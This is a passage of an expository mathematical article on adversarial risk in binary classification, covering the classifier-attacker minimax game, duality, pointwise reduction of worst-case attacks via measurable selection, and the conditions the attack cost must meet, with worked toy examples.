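# Duality reductions for adversarial risk: from a minimax over classifiers to a pointwise worst-case attack

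## What game do the classifier and the attacker play?

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or "benign" or "malignant" to a scan. Many trained classifiers, especially neural networks, give a different label after a change to the input so small that a person would not notice it. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. They have also made physical ones, such as a stop sign with stickers that cause a vision system to misread it. The *adversarial risk* of a classifier is its expected loss after an attacker has altered the inputs as harmfully as the rules allow.

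Researchers often study this risk as a zero-sum game between a classifier and an attacker. The classifier picks a classification rule to keep the loss low, while the attacker corrupts the data to raise it. The attacker must search over every way of corrupting a whole probability distribution. Under suitable assumptions, duality results reduce this search to one maximisation at each data point, and a further theorem shows that the players can swap their order of play.

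### Labels, scores and losses

Inputs x lie in a space X with a distance d, and each input has a true label i, either +1 or −1. For a set A of inputs, the class measure μᵢ(A) is the probability that a random data point has label i and an input in A. The two class measures have total mass 1, and μ₁(X) is the share of the data with label +1. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) uses this convention. *On a Class of Adversarial Classification Problems which admit a Continuous Solution* (Carlier and Sylvestre, 2025) rescales each class measure to mass 1 and drops the label frequencies, but otherwise formulates the game in nearly the same way.

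The classifier chooses a score function h, which gives every input a real number. A positive score means label +1, a negative score means label −1, and a score far from zero expresses confidence. The score itself is a *soft* classifier; its sign is a *hard* one. A loss ℓᵢ(t) is the charge for giving score t to an input whose true label is i. Three losses recur:

| Loss | ℓᵢ(t) | Correct sign, score ½ from zero | Wrong sign, score ½ from zero |
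|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if i·t ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hinge | max(0, 1 − i·t) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| logistic | log(1 + e^(−i·t)) | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The ordinary risk, with no attacker present, is

R(h) = Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ(h(x)) dμᵢ(x),

and for the 0-1 loss this is just the error rate. Minimising the error count on a sample is NP-hard in general, as Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, recall, so training usually minimises a *surrogate loss* such as the hinge or the logistic. For classifiers that output label probabilities there is another version of the error count: Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, charge 1 minus the probability given to the true label.

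Without an attacker, the classifier can minimise the risk one input at a time. If a fraction η of the data at x has label +1, the lowest possible error there is the smaller of η and 1 − η, regardless of the classifier's predictions at other inputs. With an attacker, the classifier can't treat inputs separately, because its score at a point z affects the loss on every input that the attacker can move to z. The pointwise reductions therefore concern the attacker's problem, with the classifier held fixed.

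*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) gives an example that can be worked by hand. Half of the data is at x = 0 with label −1, and a quarter is at each of x = −1 and x = +1 with label +1. The score h₁(x) = −x − ½ has the correct sign at −1 and 0 but not at +1, so its error rate is ¼. Its mirror image, h₂(x) = x − ½, is wrong only at −1 and has the same error rate.

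### What the attacker may do

The attacker knows the true label and can replace the input x with another input z, but cannot change the label. Each replacement has a nonnegative attack cost cᵢ(x,z) that may depend on the label. An infinite cost means the replacement is not allowed, and leaving the input unchanged has zero cost, cᵢ(x,x) = 0.

An *attack map* Sᵢ sends each input x with label i to one altered input Sᵢ(x). Suppose the attacker in the three-point example may move any input by at most 1. The attacker then moves 0 to −1, where the score is +½, and −1 to 0, where the score is −½, against h₁, and leaves +1 alone because h₁ already gets it wrong. This raises the error rate from ¼ to 1.

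An *attack plan* γᵢ is more flexible than a map. It is a measure on pairs (x,z), and γᵢ(A×B) is the mass of label-i data that starts in A and ends in B. The attacker cannot choose where the data starts, so the first marginal of γᵢ must equal μᵢ, that is, γᵢ(A×X) = μᵢ(A) for every A. A plan can split the mass at a single input, for example by sending half of the data at 0 to −1 and the other half to +1. A map Sᵢ corresponds to the plan that puts all its mass on the pairs (x, Sᵢ(x)), so the best plan does at least as well as the best map. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) found that maps, randomised rules and shifted distributions had all been used to define adversarial risk, often without a check that the definitions agree.

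The attacker's payoff adds up the losses on the altered data and subtracts what the alterations cost:

J(h,γ) = Σᵢ ∫ [ℓᵢ(h(z)) − cᵢ(x,z)] dγᵢ(x,z).

The attacker maximizes J and the classifier minimizes it. If the attacker moves nothing, J equals the ordinary risk, so a best attack yields at least that much.

Several papers write the same game in terms of the corrupted data alone. The attacker picks the distribution νᵢ of the altered inputs, which is the second marginal of γᵢ, and incurs the *optimal transport cost* from μᵢ to νᵢ, the minimum cost of a plan that turns μᵢ into νᵢ. The two forms are equivalent because an attacker who wants a given νᵢ has no reason to use a plan with a higher cost.

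### Who moves first

If the classifier h moves first, the attacker sees it and responds with a *best reply*, an attack that is optimal against h. The result is the *upper value*, inf_h sup_γ J(h,γ). If the attacker moves first, it chooses a *committed attack* and the classifier adapts to it. The result is the *lower value*, sup_γ inf_h J(h,γ). The upper value is the natural one for security because an attacker can usually study a system after its release.

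Moving second can only help. For every h and every γ,

inf_h′ J(h′,γ) ≤ J(h,γ) ≤ sup_γ′ J(h,γ′).

The left end does not depend on h and the right end does not depend on γ, so the supremum of the left end over γ is at most the infimum of the right end over h. The lower value therefore never exceeds the upper value. This result is called *weak duality*, and it holds without any assumptions on the losses or the costs.

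The inequality can be strict, as Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) stress for their own version of the game in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. Suppose the classifier in the three-point example must choose between h₁ and h₂. If it moves first, its error rate is 1 either way, so the upper value is 1. If the attacker moves first, it can send both outer points, which hold half of the data, to 0, where both scores err on them. The other half starts at 0. h₁ errs on it only if it lands at −½ or further left, and h₂ only if it lands at +½ or further right, so no single destination makes both err. The attacker's best choice is to split that mass evenly between −1 and +1. Each score then errs on half of it, and the lower value is ½ + ¼ = ¾.

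The gap exists because the set of classifiers is so small. If we add the constant score h = 1, which errs only on the label −1, the upper value drops to ½. The lower value also drops to ½ and no further, because an attacker who moves all the data to 0 leaves equal amounts of both labels there, and no score can then err on less than half the data.

### Hard budgets and penalties

The most common rule for the attacker is a *hard budget* ε. The cost is 0 if d(x,z) ≤ ε and infinite otherwise. For CIFAR, a standard collection of small colour photographs, Pinot and colleagues give 0.031 as a typical ε when the distance is the largest change to any pixel value, or about 8 steps on a 255-step scale. A plan that moves any positive mass further than ε has payoff −∞, so the attacker stays within the budget and pays nothing. If the attacker can also treat each input separately, the upper value becomes

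inf_h Σᵢ ∫ sup{ ℓᵢ(h(z)) : d(x,z) ≤ ε } dμᵢ(x).

This is the *adversarial training* objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) centred *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* on it, optimising the parameters of a neural network instead of choosing h freely. They interpret the inner maximisation as attacking a given network and the outer minimisation as training a robust one. Problems of this form are much older than neural networks, and the paper traces them to the statistician Abraham Wald.

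In a *penalised attack*, the penalty for moving a point is finite and is subtracted from the attacker's gain. Suppose the penalty in the three-point example is 1 per unit of distance and the classifier uses h₁. The points −1 and 0 are each ½ away from −½, where the score is zero and the 0-1 loss in the table counts an error for either label. Moving either point there gains 1 and incurs a penalty of ½. The point +1 is already misclassified, so it stays put. The attacker's payoff is ¼ + ¾ · ½ = ⅝, although the error rate after the attack is 1. If the penalty is above 2 per unit of distance, the attacker moves nothing and the payoff falls back to ¼. The penalised value is the error rate after the attack minus the average penalty, so it can't be read as an error rate. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that call this value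 the adversarial risk too.

Penalties also change which moves the attacker makes. A hard budget doesn't penalize moves within ε, so the attacker loses nothing by shifting inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, or inputs too far from the decision boundary to cross it. Pinot and colleagues keep the hard budget and add a small penalty, either a fixed amount for each input moved or an amount proportional to the distance. In both cases the attacker does best by moving only the inputs it can push across the boundary, and with the distance penalty it moves them exactly as far as the boundary.

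An *average budget* limits the mean cost over the data distribution, so the attacker can use less of it on some inputs and more on others. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) starts from such a budget ρ and replaces it with a penalty λ per unit of cost. For a continuous loss and a continuous cost, the worst expected loss under the average budget equals the minimum, over λ ≥ 0, of the sum of λρ and the value of the penalised attack at λ. With λ fixed, the inputs no longer share a budget, so the attacker can again solve a separate problem for each one.

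Kim and Kwon connect the hard budget to the penalties through the cost (d(x,z)/ε)^p. With p = 10, a move of half the budget has a cost of about 0.001, and a move of twice the budget has a cost of 1,024. As p grows, the cost tends to 0 inside the budget and to infinity outside it, but stays at 1 at distance exactly ε. They prefer the smoother cost because the value under a hard budget can jump. Suppose half of the data is at one point on a line with label +1, and the other half is at a second point exactly 2ε away with label −1. The attacker moves both to the midpoint, and no classifier can get an error rate below ½. If the two points are any farther apart, some classifier has an error rate of 0 under attack. Kim and Kwon work through a three-class example in which the optimal risk similarly falls from ⅔ to ⅓. These jumps are awkward for statistics because a value computed from a sample need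 not approach the population value.

### When a best attack exists

The attacker may be able to approach a payoff without reaching it, because a supremum need not be a maximum. A condition on the function and a condition on the set rule this out.

The 0-1 loss of h₁ on label −1 is 1 to the left of −½ and 0 to the right. If the loss at −½ itself is 1, the function is *upper semicontinuous*, which means that its value at a limit point is never below the limit of nearby values. If the loss at −½ is 0, the function is *lower semicontinuous*, which means that its value at a limit point is never above the limit of nearby values. An attacker who starts at 0, and whose gain is the loss minus the distance moved, looks for the nearest point where the loss is 1. In the upper semicontinuous case, that point is −½ and the attacker gains ½. In the lower semicontinuous case, there is no nearest such point,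 so the attacker can get arbitrarily close to a gain of ½ but never reach it.

So the treatment of a zero score matters. Meunier and colleagues count it as an error for both labels, which makes the 0-1 loss upper semicontinuous whenever h is continuous. Frank and Niles-Weed assign a zero score to the label −1, so the loss for that label is 0 where the score is zero.

The condition on the set is *compactness*, which means that every sequence in the set has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. In Euclidean space the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones, so images with pixel values between 0 and 1 form a compact set. An upper semicontinuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. Compactness ensures that a sequence of better and better attacks has a subsequence that converges to an attack in the set, and upper semicontinuity ensures that the payoff does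 not drop at the limit.

The attacker at x maximises z ↦ ℓᵢ(h(z)) − cᵢ(x,z). Because the cost is subtracted, it must be *lower* semicontinuous for the difference to be upper semicontinuous. The hard budget is lower semicontinuous because it permits a move of exactly ε. It would not be if it permitted only distances strictly below ε.

### Three claims to keep apart

Papers on adversarial risk often speak of "duality" for any of three statements, which need separate arguments.

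- **Splitting.** For a fixed h, the attacker's supremum over all plans equals a sum of pointwise problems: sup_γ J(h,γ) = Σᵢ ∫ sup_z [ℓᵢ(h(z)) − cᵢ(x,z)] dμᵢ(x).
- **One map.** For a fixed h, there is an attack map Sᵢ for each label that solves all of these pointwise problems at once and is regular enough to integrate. The attacker then gains nothing from randomising.
- **Swapping the order.** The upper value equals the lower value, which is *strong duality*.

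Carlier and Sylvestre prove all three when X is compact, the losses are convex, the costs are lower semicontinuous and h ranges over all continuous functions. Their proof covers the hinge and logistic losses but not the 0-1 loss, which is not convex.

Splitting can hold even when no map attains the supremum. In the cliff example, if the score takes its lower value at the edge, the pointwise supremum is still ½, and maps can get arbitrarily close to it but never reach it. Splitting and the existence of a best map also don't determine whether the order of play matters, because both concern a single known classifier. In the three-point example, the attacker has a best map against h₁ and another against h₂, and each can be found one input at a time. Yet when h₁ and h₂ are the only scores available, the upper value is still 1 and the lower value ¾.

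## Why can the attack be worked out one input at a time?

Against a known classifier, an attack plan amounts to a rule that sends each input x to a random destination z. The attacker's expected gain at x is the average, over possible destinations, of the loss at z minus the transport cost from x to z. An average never exceeds the largest value being averaged, so always choosing the best destination does at least as well as choosing at random. The attacker can also choose the destination for each input independently, because there is no limit on how much altered data it can send to one point.

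That is most of the argument. Two gaps remain: a best destination has to exist for each input, and the separate choices have to combine into a map that one can integrate. Carlier and Sylvestre close both in a few lines for a compact metric space X, a continuous score h and lower semicontinuous costs. Their losses are convex, but for a fixed h they use only the continuity that convexity brings with it. Write

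gᵢ(x,z) = ℓᵢ(h(z)) − cᵢ(x,z) and φᵢ(x) = max_z gᵢ(x,z).

The result is

max_γ J(h,γ) = Σᵢ ∫ φᵢ(x) dμᵢ(x),

and one attack map per label attains the maximum.

### No plan beats the pointwise maximum

Take any plan γᵢ. By the definition of φᵢ, gᵢ(x,z) ≤ φᵢ(x) for every pair (x,z). Integrating both sides over the plan gives

∫ gᵢ(x,z) dγᵢ(x,z) ≤ ∫ φᵢ(x) dγᵢ(x,z) = ∫ φᵢ(x) dμᵢ(x).

The last equality holds because φᵢ depends only on x and the first marginal of γᵢ is μᵢ. Summing over the two labels bounds J(h,γ) for every plan γ.

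The same line shows which plans are optimal. A plan's shortfall is the integral of φᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x,z). The integrand is never negative, so the shortfall is zero exactly when the plan puts all its mass on pairs where z is a best destination for x. A randomised plan can therefore match the best map by mixing equally good destinations, but it can't do better.

The bound is useful only if the maximum in φᵢ exists. It does, because X is compact and a continuous loss minus a lower semicontinuous cost is upper semicontinuous in z. The maximum is finite because cᵢ(x,x) = 0 means the attacker can stay at x at zero cost, so φᵢ(x) is at least ℓᵢ(h(x)), which is nonnegative. The best destinations are the points z with gᵢ(x,z) ≥ φᵢ(x). This set is closed by upper semicontinuity, and therefore compact because X is compact.

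### A worked example

Let the inputs lie in [0,1], all with label +1, and let the score be h(z) = 4z − 2. The hinge loss at z is then max(0, 3 − 4z). It falls from 3 at z = 0 to 0 at z = 0.75 and stays at 0, so the attacker wants to push inputs to the left. Let the cost of moving an input from x to z be 10(x − z)².

On the sloping part of the loss, the attacker maximises 3 − 4z − 10(x − z)². The derivative in z is −4 + 20(x − z), which is zero at z = x − 0.2. Moving the input further than this adds more cost than loss. The maximum value is 3.4 − 4x. If x is below 0.2, then x − 0.2 lies outside the interval, so the best destination is 0. If x is above 0.75, the attacker can also leave the input where it is, with loss and cost both 0. This is better when 3.4 − 4x is below 0, that is, when x is above 0.85.

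| x | Best destination | Loss at x | Loss at destination | Cost | φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 or 0.85 | 0 | 0.4 or 0 | 0.4 or 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the attack map is S(x) = 0 below 0.2, S(x) = x − 0.2 from 0.2 to 0.85, and S(x) = x above 0.85. At 0.85, both destinations give the same payoff. If the inputs are uniform on [0,1], the ordinary risk is 1.125. The attack raises the loss to 1.705 at a cost of about 0.287. The payoff is therefore about 1.418, and no randomised plan can achieve a higher one.

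The row for 0.8 shows how a numerical search can fail. The loss is flat around 0.8, so a search that starts there and follows the slope doesn't move, although a better point lies 0.2 away. The reduction concerns the true maximum at each input, and finding that maximum numerically is a separate problem.

### Ties, and why the choice needs a theorem

With the quadratic cost there is only one tie, at a single input. Now let the cost be 4|x − z|. For x ≤ 0.75 and any z between 0 and x, the attacker gets

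3 − 4z − 4(x − z) = 3 − 4x.

The z cancels because moving left raises the loss by exactly the cost of the move, so every point of [0,x] is an optimal destination. Moving right lowers the loss and adds a cost. The attack leaves inputs above 0.75 unchanged.

Any choice from [0,x] is optimal for the input x, but an arbitrary collection of such choices need not be an attack. The axiom of choice implies that [0,0.75] has a subset E so irregular that it has no length. Suppose the attacker sends every x in E to 0 and leaves the other inputs unchanged. Each move is optimal, but if the inputs are uniform, the share of the data moved to 0 would have to be the length of E, which does not exist. The altered data therefore has no distribution, so the rule does not correspond to any plan.

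To exclude such rules, we require S to be a *Borel map*. The Borel sets are the sets built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions, and the measures μᵢ assign a mass to each of them. A map is Borel if, for every Borel set B, the inputs it sends into B form a Borel set. In this example, two such maps are easy to find. One leaves every input alone, and the other sends every input up to 0.75 to the point 0. Both have a payoff of 1.125, the same as the ordinary risk, but the first leaves the error rate at 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.75.

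For a general h there is no formula to inspect, and a Borel choice is not guaranteed. In *Nonexistence of measurable optimal selections*, Burgess and Maitra (1992) constructed a one-step decision problem in which every state has an optimal action, but no Borel rule selects an optimal action in every state. They started with a non-Borel function that takes values in a compact space and has a Borel graph.

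Carlier and Sylvestre rely on Proposition 7.33 of Bertsekas and Shreve's *Stochastic Optimal Control* (1978). The original is stated for minima, and *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) states it for maxima. Let D be a closed set of permitted pairs (x,z), where z ranges over a compact metrizable space, and let g be upper semicontinuous on D. Then the maximum of g(x,z) over the permitted z is an upper semicontinuous function of x, and some Borel map sends every x that has a permitted z to a maximiser. Requiring D to be closed excludes the graph that Burgess and Maitra started from, because a function with a closed graph is continuous if it maps into a compact space.

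On the interval, one can prove the proposition directly by always taking the leftmost best destination. To show that the pointwise maximum φ is upper semicontinuous, let xₙ converge to x along a sequence on which φ(xₙ) also converges, and let zₙ be a best destination for xₙ. By compactness, some subsequence of the zₙ converges to a point z. Upper semicontinuity of g then gives lim φ(xₙ) ≤ g(x,z) ≤ φ(x). The same argument shows that φₐ(x), the maximum over destinations z ≤ a, is upper semicontinuous. Let s(x) be the leftmost best destination. Then s(x) ≤ a exactly when some best destination lies in [0,a], that is, when φₐ(x) = φ(x). Upper semicontinuous functions are Borel, so the set of inputs where φₐ = φ is Borel. This holds for every a, so s is a Borel map. In several dimensions, one can choose the best destination with the smallest first coordinate, break ties by the smallest second coordinate,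 and so on.

This argument lets x and z vary together, so it uses lower semicontinuity of the cost in the pair (x,z). Showing that a best destination exists for one fixed x required lower semicontinuity only in z. Joint semicontinuity is convenient but not essential. *A minimax approach to duality for linear distributional sensitivity testing* (2023) selects minimisers on a compact space with a theorem that requires the function only to be Borel in the pair and lower semicontinuous in the second variable.

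### The map attains the bound

Let Sᵢ be the Borel map that the proposition supplies for label i. The corresponding plan, usually written (id, Sᵢ)#μᵢ, puts all its mass on the pairs (x, Sᵢ(x)). Its payoff is

∫ gᵢ(x, Sᵢ(x)) dμᵢ(x) = ∫ φᵢ(x) dμᵢ(x),

which is the upper bound. The proof is complete.

The proof does not use a minimax theorem, because the score h is fixed throughout and the order of play does not arise. It also does not use convexity of the loss for its own sake, or any notion of convergence for plans. Carlier and Sylvestre use a convex duality theorem only afterwards, to show that the players can swap their order. The pointwise formula for a best reply would still hold if that theorem failed for some loss.

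A plan that produced the same altered data as the optimal plan at a lower transport cost would collect the same loss, so its payoff would exceed the maximum, which is impossible. The map therefore moves the data to its new distribution at the optimal transport cost, even though the attacker considers only one input at a time. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove this for squared Euclidean distance.

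### The general rule behind it

Analysts know the exchange of a supremum and an integral as an *interchange rule*, and they use it in economics, finance and the calculus of variations as well. For a class 𝒮 of maps, the rule is

sup over S in 𝒮 of ∫ g(x,S(x)) dμ(x) = ∫ sup_z g(x,z) dμ(x).

The left side is never larger than the right. *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions* (Bùi and Combettes, 2023) gives broad conditions for equality. Equality holds when destinations lie in a vector space such as ℝᵐ, the pointwise supremum is measurable, some map has a payoff whose integral is not −∞, and there is a sequence of measurable maps S₁, S₂, … whose payoffs come arbitrarily close to the supremum at almost every x. These conditions don't require compactness or the existence of a best destination.

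The proof divides the inputs into n groups, according to which of the first n maps in the sequence gives the highest payoff there, and splices the maps together by using each one on its own group. As n grows, the payoff of the spliced map rises to the pointwise supremum at almost every input, so its integral converges to the integral of the supremum by the monotone convergence theorem. The full proof also trims the maps so that they stay inside 𝒮. If the common value is finite, a map is optimal exactly when it sends almost every input to a best destination.

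The rule only compares maps with other maps, so covering randomised plans also requires the one-line bound from the start of the proof.

The attacker must therefore be able to splice, which means using one map on some inputs and another map on the rest. Some natural restrictions prevent this. In the three-point example with the score h₁(x) = −x − ½, an attacker who can move each input separately by up to 1 raises the error rate to 1. Suppose instead that the attacker must apply the same shift to every input, whatever its label. The point 0 becomes an error only if it moves left by at least ½, and the point −1 only if it moves right by at least ½. No single shift does both, and the attacker's best shift gives an error rate of ¾. An average budget also prevents splicing. One map may use the whole budget on the left half of the data and another may use it all on the right half, so a splice that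 takes each map on the half it changes would exceed the budget.

Requiring the attack map to be continuous is a milder restriction. In the quadratic example, the best map jumps from 0.65 to 0.85 at x = 0.85. With uniform inputs, an attacker can replace the jump with a steep ramp and get arbitrarily close to the best map's payoff of 1.418, but no continuous map reaches it.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use an interchange rule of this kind for a penalised attack on all of ℝᵐ, with cost λ‖x − z‖². Because ℝᵐ is not compact, they need another way to guarantee that a best destination exists. They assume that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so a move of length r gains at most Lr − λr² over staying put. This bound is negative once r exceeds L/λ, so the search can stop at that radius. The gain is never more than L²/(4λ). In the example on the interval, L = 4 and λ = 10, so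 the attacker can gain at most 0.4, and gains exactly that at every input from 0.2 to 0.75.

The selection theorem is unnecessary when the data is finite. With N training examples, the attacker picks one maximiser for each, so measurability is not an issue. This covers every computation on a training set. The theorem matters for statements about the population the examples come from, such as a claim that the risk under attack on a sample approaches the risk under attack on the population as the sample grows.

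### Hard budgets and randomised classifiers

The proof covers a hard budget without changes, since the budget's cost is lower semicontinuous. One can also take D to be the closed set of pairs at distance at most ε and drop the cost.

Meunier and colleagues prove a version for hard budgets that is more general in three ways. Closed balls must be compact, but the whole space need not be. The loss must be bounded but only needs to be upper semicontinuous, which allows the 0-1 loss when the score is continuous and a zero score counts as an error. The classifier may also be random, drawing its score from a known distribution each time it labels an input. The attacker then maximizes the expected loss, which is also upper semicontinuous in the destination, so the same reasoning applies. They conclude that an attacker who can move each input to a random point in its ball has exactly the same power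 as one who moves it to a single point.

Scattering adds nothing in the paper's own example. Suppose the classifier tosses a fair coin to choose between h₁ and its mirror image h₂. The attacker again moves both outer points to 0, where both scores err. Sending the data at 0 to −1 makes only h₁ err, and sending it to +1 makes only h₂ err, so either choice works half the time and the error rate is ¾. Splitting that data between the two destinations also gives ¾. This conclusion depends on the attacker knowing the coin's odds; an attacker who has to commit before the classifier chooses may need the split.

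To pick the destinations, Meunier and colleagues use a different selection result from the same book, Proposition 7.50. Its map is *universally measurable*, a weaker property than being Borel. For any given data distribution, the map agrees with a Borel map except on a set of probability zero, so the difference doesn't affect the risk. Requiring only this weaker property lets the result cover far rougher payoffs. *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* (2021) restates the result as saying that the map picks an optimal choice wherever one exists and, where none exists but the optimal value is finite, comes within any chosen tolerance of that value. This offers a way to handle discontinuous classifiers.

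According to Meunier and colleagues, Pydi and Jog proposed a similar randomised attacker in 2020, but measurability problems led them to leave open how it related to the usual pointwise definition of adversarial risk.

### What the defender gains

For a classifier who moves first, evaluating a single h means searching over all plans. Substituting the formula for the best reply removes that search:

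upper value = inf_h Σᵢ ∫ max_z [ℓᵢ(h(z)) − cᵢ(x,z)] dμᵢ(x).

The remaining problem is to minimize over h, with one maximum to compute for each input. If the losses are convex, the whole expression is convex in h, so any local minimum is global. For fixed x and z, h(z) is linear in h, so ℓᵢ(h(z)) is convex in h, and it stays convex after subtracting the cost, which does not depend on h. Taking the maximum over z and then integrating over x also preserves convexity.

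In the three-point example, with a hard budget of 1 on the interval [−2,2], h₁ and h₂ each have an adversarial hinge risk of 2. Their average is the constant score −½, which has a risk of 1, well within the upper bound of 2 that convexity guarantees. The 0-1 loss has no such guarantee. On an input with label +1, the scores −3 and 1 have losses 1 and 0, but their average, −1, has loss 1, which is above the average loss of ½.

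Carlier and Sylvestre also rewrite the problem without the inner maximum. They treat φ₁ and φ₋₁ as further unknowns and minimise Σᵢ ∫ φᵢ dμᵢ subject to

φᵢ(x) + cᵢ(x,z) ≥ ℓᵢ(h(z)) for all x and z.

On a grid of N points with the hinge loss, this is a linear programme with N unknown scores and 2N unknown values of φ. The constraints are φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and, for each pair (x,z) with finite cost, φᵢ(x) + cᵢ(x,z) ≥ 1 − i·h(z). For N = 100, the programme has 300 unknowns and at most 20,200 constraints, and standard software solves it easily. The problem is convex in h when h can be any function, but this convexity does not carry over to the weights of a neural network, because the score is not a linear function of the weights.

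## What must be true of the attack cost?

The proof above assumed that the attack cost adds up over the data, is lower semicontinuous, is defined on a compact space, and is zero for an unchanged input. Few of these properties are needed to calculate the value of the best attack. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) covers costs that add up over the data on any complete separable metric space, such as Euclidean space. If leaving an input unchanged has zero cost, it is enough for the loss and the cost to be measurable for the attacker's supremum over plans to equal the integral of the pointwise suprema. For a known classifier, semicontinuity and compactness therefore mainly affect whether some attack attains that value.

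### A cost that adds up over the data

In the payoff J, the attack cost of a route is proportional to the mass moved along it. The payoff is therefore linear in the plan, so a half-and-half mixture of two plans has a payoff halfway between theirs. The proof used this linearity when it treated the payoff of a plan as an average of g(x,z) over pairs of inputs and destinations.

Suppose all the data is at 0, the loss is 1 at every z ≥ 1 and 0 elsewhere, and moving an input costs the distance moved. Suppose also that the attacker's penalty is C² instead of C, where C is the total cost. An attacker who moves a fraction q of the data to 1 has C = q and a payoff of q − q², which is largest at q = ½, where it equals ¼. A map has to send all the data at 0 to one place, and its best payoff is 0, from moving everything to 1 or moving nothing, so the attacker gains from randomising in this case.

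A penalty that grows more slowly than C causes a different problem. Suppose two data points each hold half of the mass, both are at distance 1 from the nearest error, and the penalty is 0.9√C. Moving one point gains 0.5 but incurs a penalty of about 0.64, so it isn't worthwhile. Moving both gains 1 for a penalty of 0.9, so it is. The best destination for one point depends on what the attacker does with the other, so the attack can't be solved separately for each point. An attacker who puts a lot of effort into building one tool and then reuses it with little effort faces a penalty of roughly this shape.

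### Open and closed balls

The cost is not lower semicontinuous if the budget permits only moves strictly shorter than ε. With the hinge loss and the score h(z) = 4z − 2 again, an attacker who may move an input with label +1 from 0.5 by at most 0.2 maximizes the loss by moving it to 0.3, where the loss is 1.8. If the move must be strictly shorter than 0.2, the supremum is still 1.8, but no attack map attains it because the attacker cannot reach 0.3.

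Whether the attacker's ball is open or closed can also change the optimal risk. *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) gives an example with two equally weighted points that have different labels and lie 2ε apart. With closed balls, the attacker can move both points to the midpoint, and the optimal risk is ½. With open balls, the balls around the two points don't overlap, so a classifier can be right on both and the optimal risk is 0. For these two points, the two risks agree at every other positive ε.

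Such disagreements are rare in general too. García Trillos and colleagues prove that the optimal open-ball and closed-ball risks agree for all but at most countably many values of ε. This is because the closed ball of radius ε contains the open ball of the same radius and lies inside every larger open ball, so the closed-ball risk at ε is at least the open-ball risk at ε and at most the open-ball risk at any larger radius. The open-ball risk never falls as the radius grows, so it has at most countably many jumps, and the two risks are equal wherever it doesn't jump.

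One technical advantage of open balls is that the worst-case loss is a Borel function for any Borel classifier. This is because the inputs from which an attacker can reach a loss above t form a union of open balls, which is open. With closed balls, the worst-case loss may not be Borel if the classifier is discontinuous.

### Destinations that run off to infinity

A continuous loss and a continuous cost don't guarantee that the attacker has a best destination if the space is unbounded. Suppose the input is x = 0, the loss at z ≥ 0 is z/(1 + z), and the cost of moving to z is min(z, 0.1). Once the attacker has moved by 0.1, moving further adds no cost and the loss keeps rising. The payoff, which is the loss minus the cost, is 0.8 at z = 9 and 0.89 at z = 99. Its supremum is 0.9, and no destination attains it.

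García Trillos and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the cost, often called *coercivity*. If the inputs xₙ and the costs c(xₙ,zₙ) stay bounded, the pairs (xₙ,zₙ) must have a convergent subsequence. In Euclidean space, this means an attacker with bounded cost can move an input only a bounded distance. The hard budget and the squared distance satisfy the condition, but a capped cost such as min(z, 0.1) does not.

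García Trillos and García Trillos also allow capped costs, as long as the cost satisfied the condition before it was capped. The example with supremum 0.9 fits their assumptions if the classifier gives the true label probability 1/(1 + z) and its loss is 1 minus that probability. The example doesn't contradict their theorems, which concern the value of the game and the form of the best classifier. Those results don't require the attacker to have a best reply to every classifier.

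In infinitely many dimensions, even a hard budget does not guarantee that a worst-case attack exists. The coordinate vectors e₁, e₂, … in the space of square-summable sequences all lie at distance 1 from the origin, but no subsequence of them converges. Let the loss have a narrow continuous bump of height 1 − 1/n at each eₙ and be zero elsewhere. An attacker who starts at the origin with ε = 1 can get arbitrarily close to a loss of 1 but never reach it. This is why the coercivity condition for a hard budget amounts to requiring that every bounded sequence in the space has a convergent subsequence.

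On an unbounded space, the payoff can also be infinite. With h(z) = 4z − 2 on the whole line, the hinge loss for label +1 eventually rises by 4 for every unit the attacker moves to the left. If the attack cost is 3 per unit, each further unit adds 1 to the payoff, which therefore grows without bound. A quadratic cost would eventually outgrow the loss and keep the payoff finite.

### Staying put and keeping the label

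The condition c(x,x) = 0 ensures that the attacker can always get a payoff equal to the ordinary risk by leaving every point in place. If every option, even staying put, cost 0.2 more, the best destinations would be the same but the payoff would fall by 0.2. The payoff could then be below the ordinary risk, so a low payoff would no longer show that the classifier is accurate on clean data. Subtracting 0.2 from the cost would fix this. Without that correction, no plan would meet an average budget of 0.1, because every plan would cost at least 0.2.

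To stop the attacker from changing labels, Meunier and colleagues define the cost on pairs of an input and a label and make it infinite whenever the label changes. The share of each label in the data then stays fixed, and the attacker's problem separates into one problem per label. The pointwise reduction doesn't need this rule. If changing a label had a cost of 0.3, the attacker would choose the best pair of destination and label for each input, and the same proof would apply, but the game would model a different threat. If changing labels were free, the attacker could give every input a label that a hard classifier did not predict, so every hard classifier would have an error rate of 1.

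### A budget shared by all the data

Like the penalty C², an average budget ρ applies to the total cost and so links the inputs. *Wasserstein duality* separates them again through the price λ that Sinha and colleagues used for continuous losses and costs. Write V(ρ) for the largest expected loss the attacker can cause within the budget. The duality formula is

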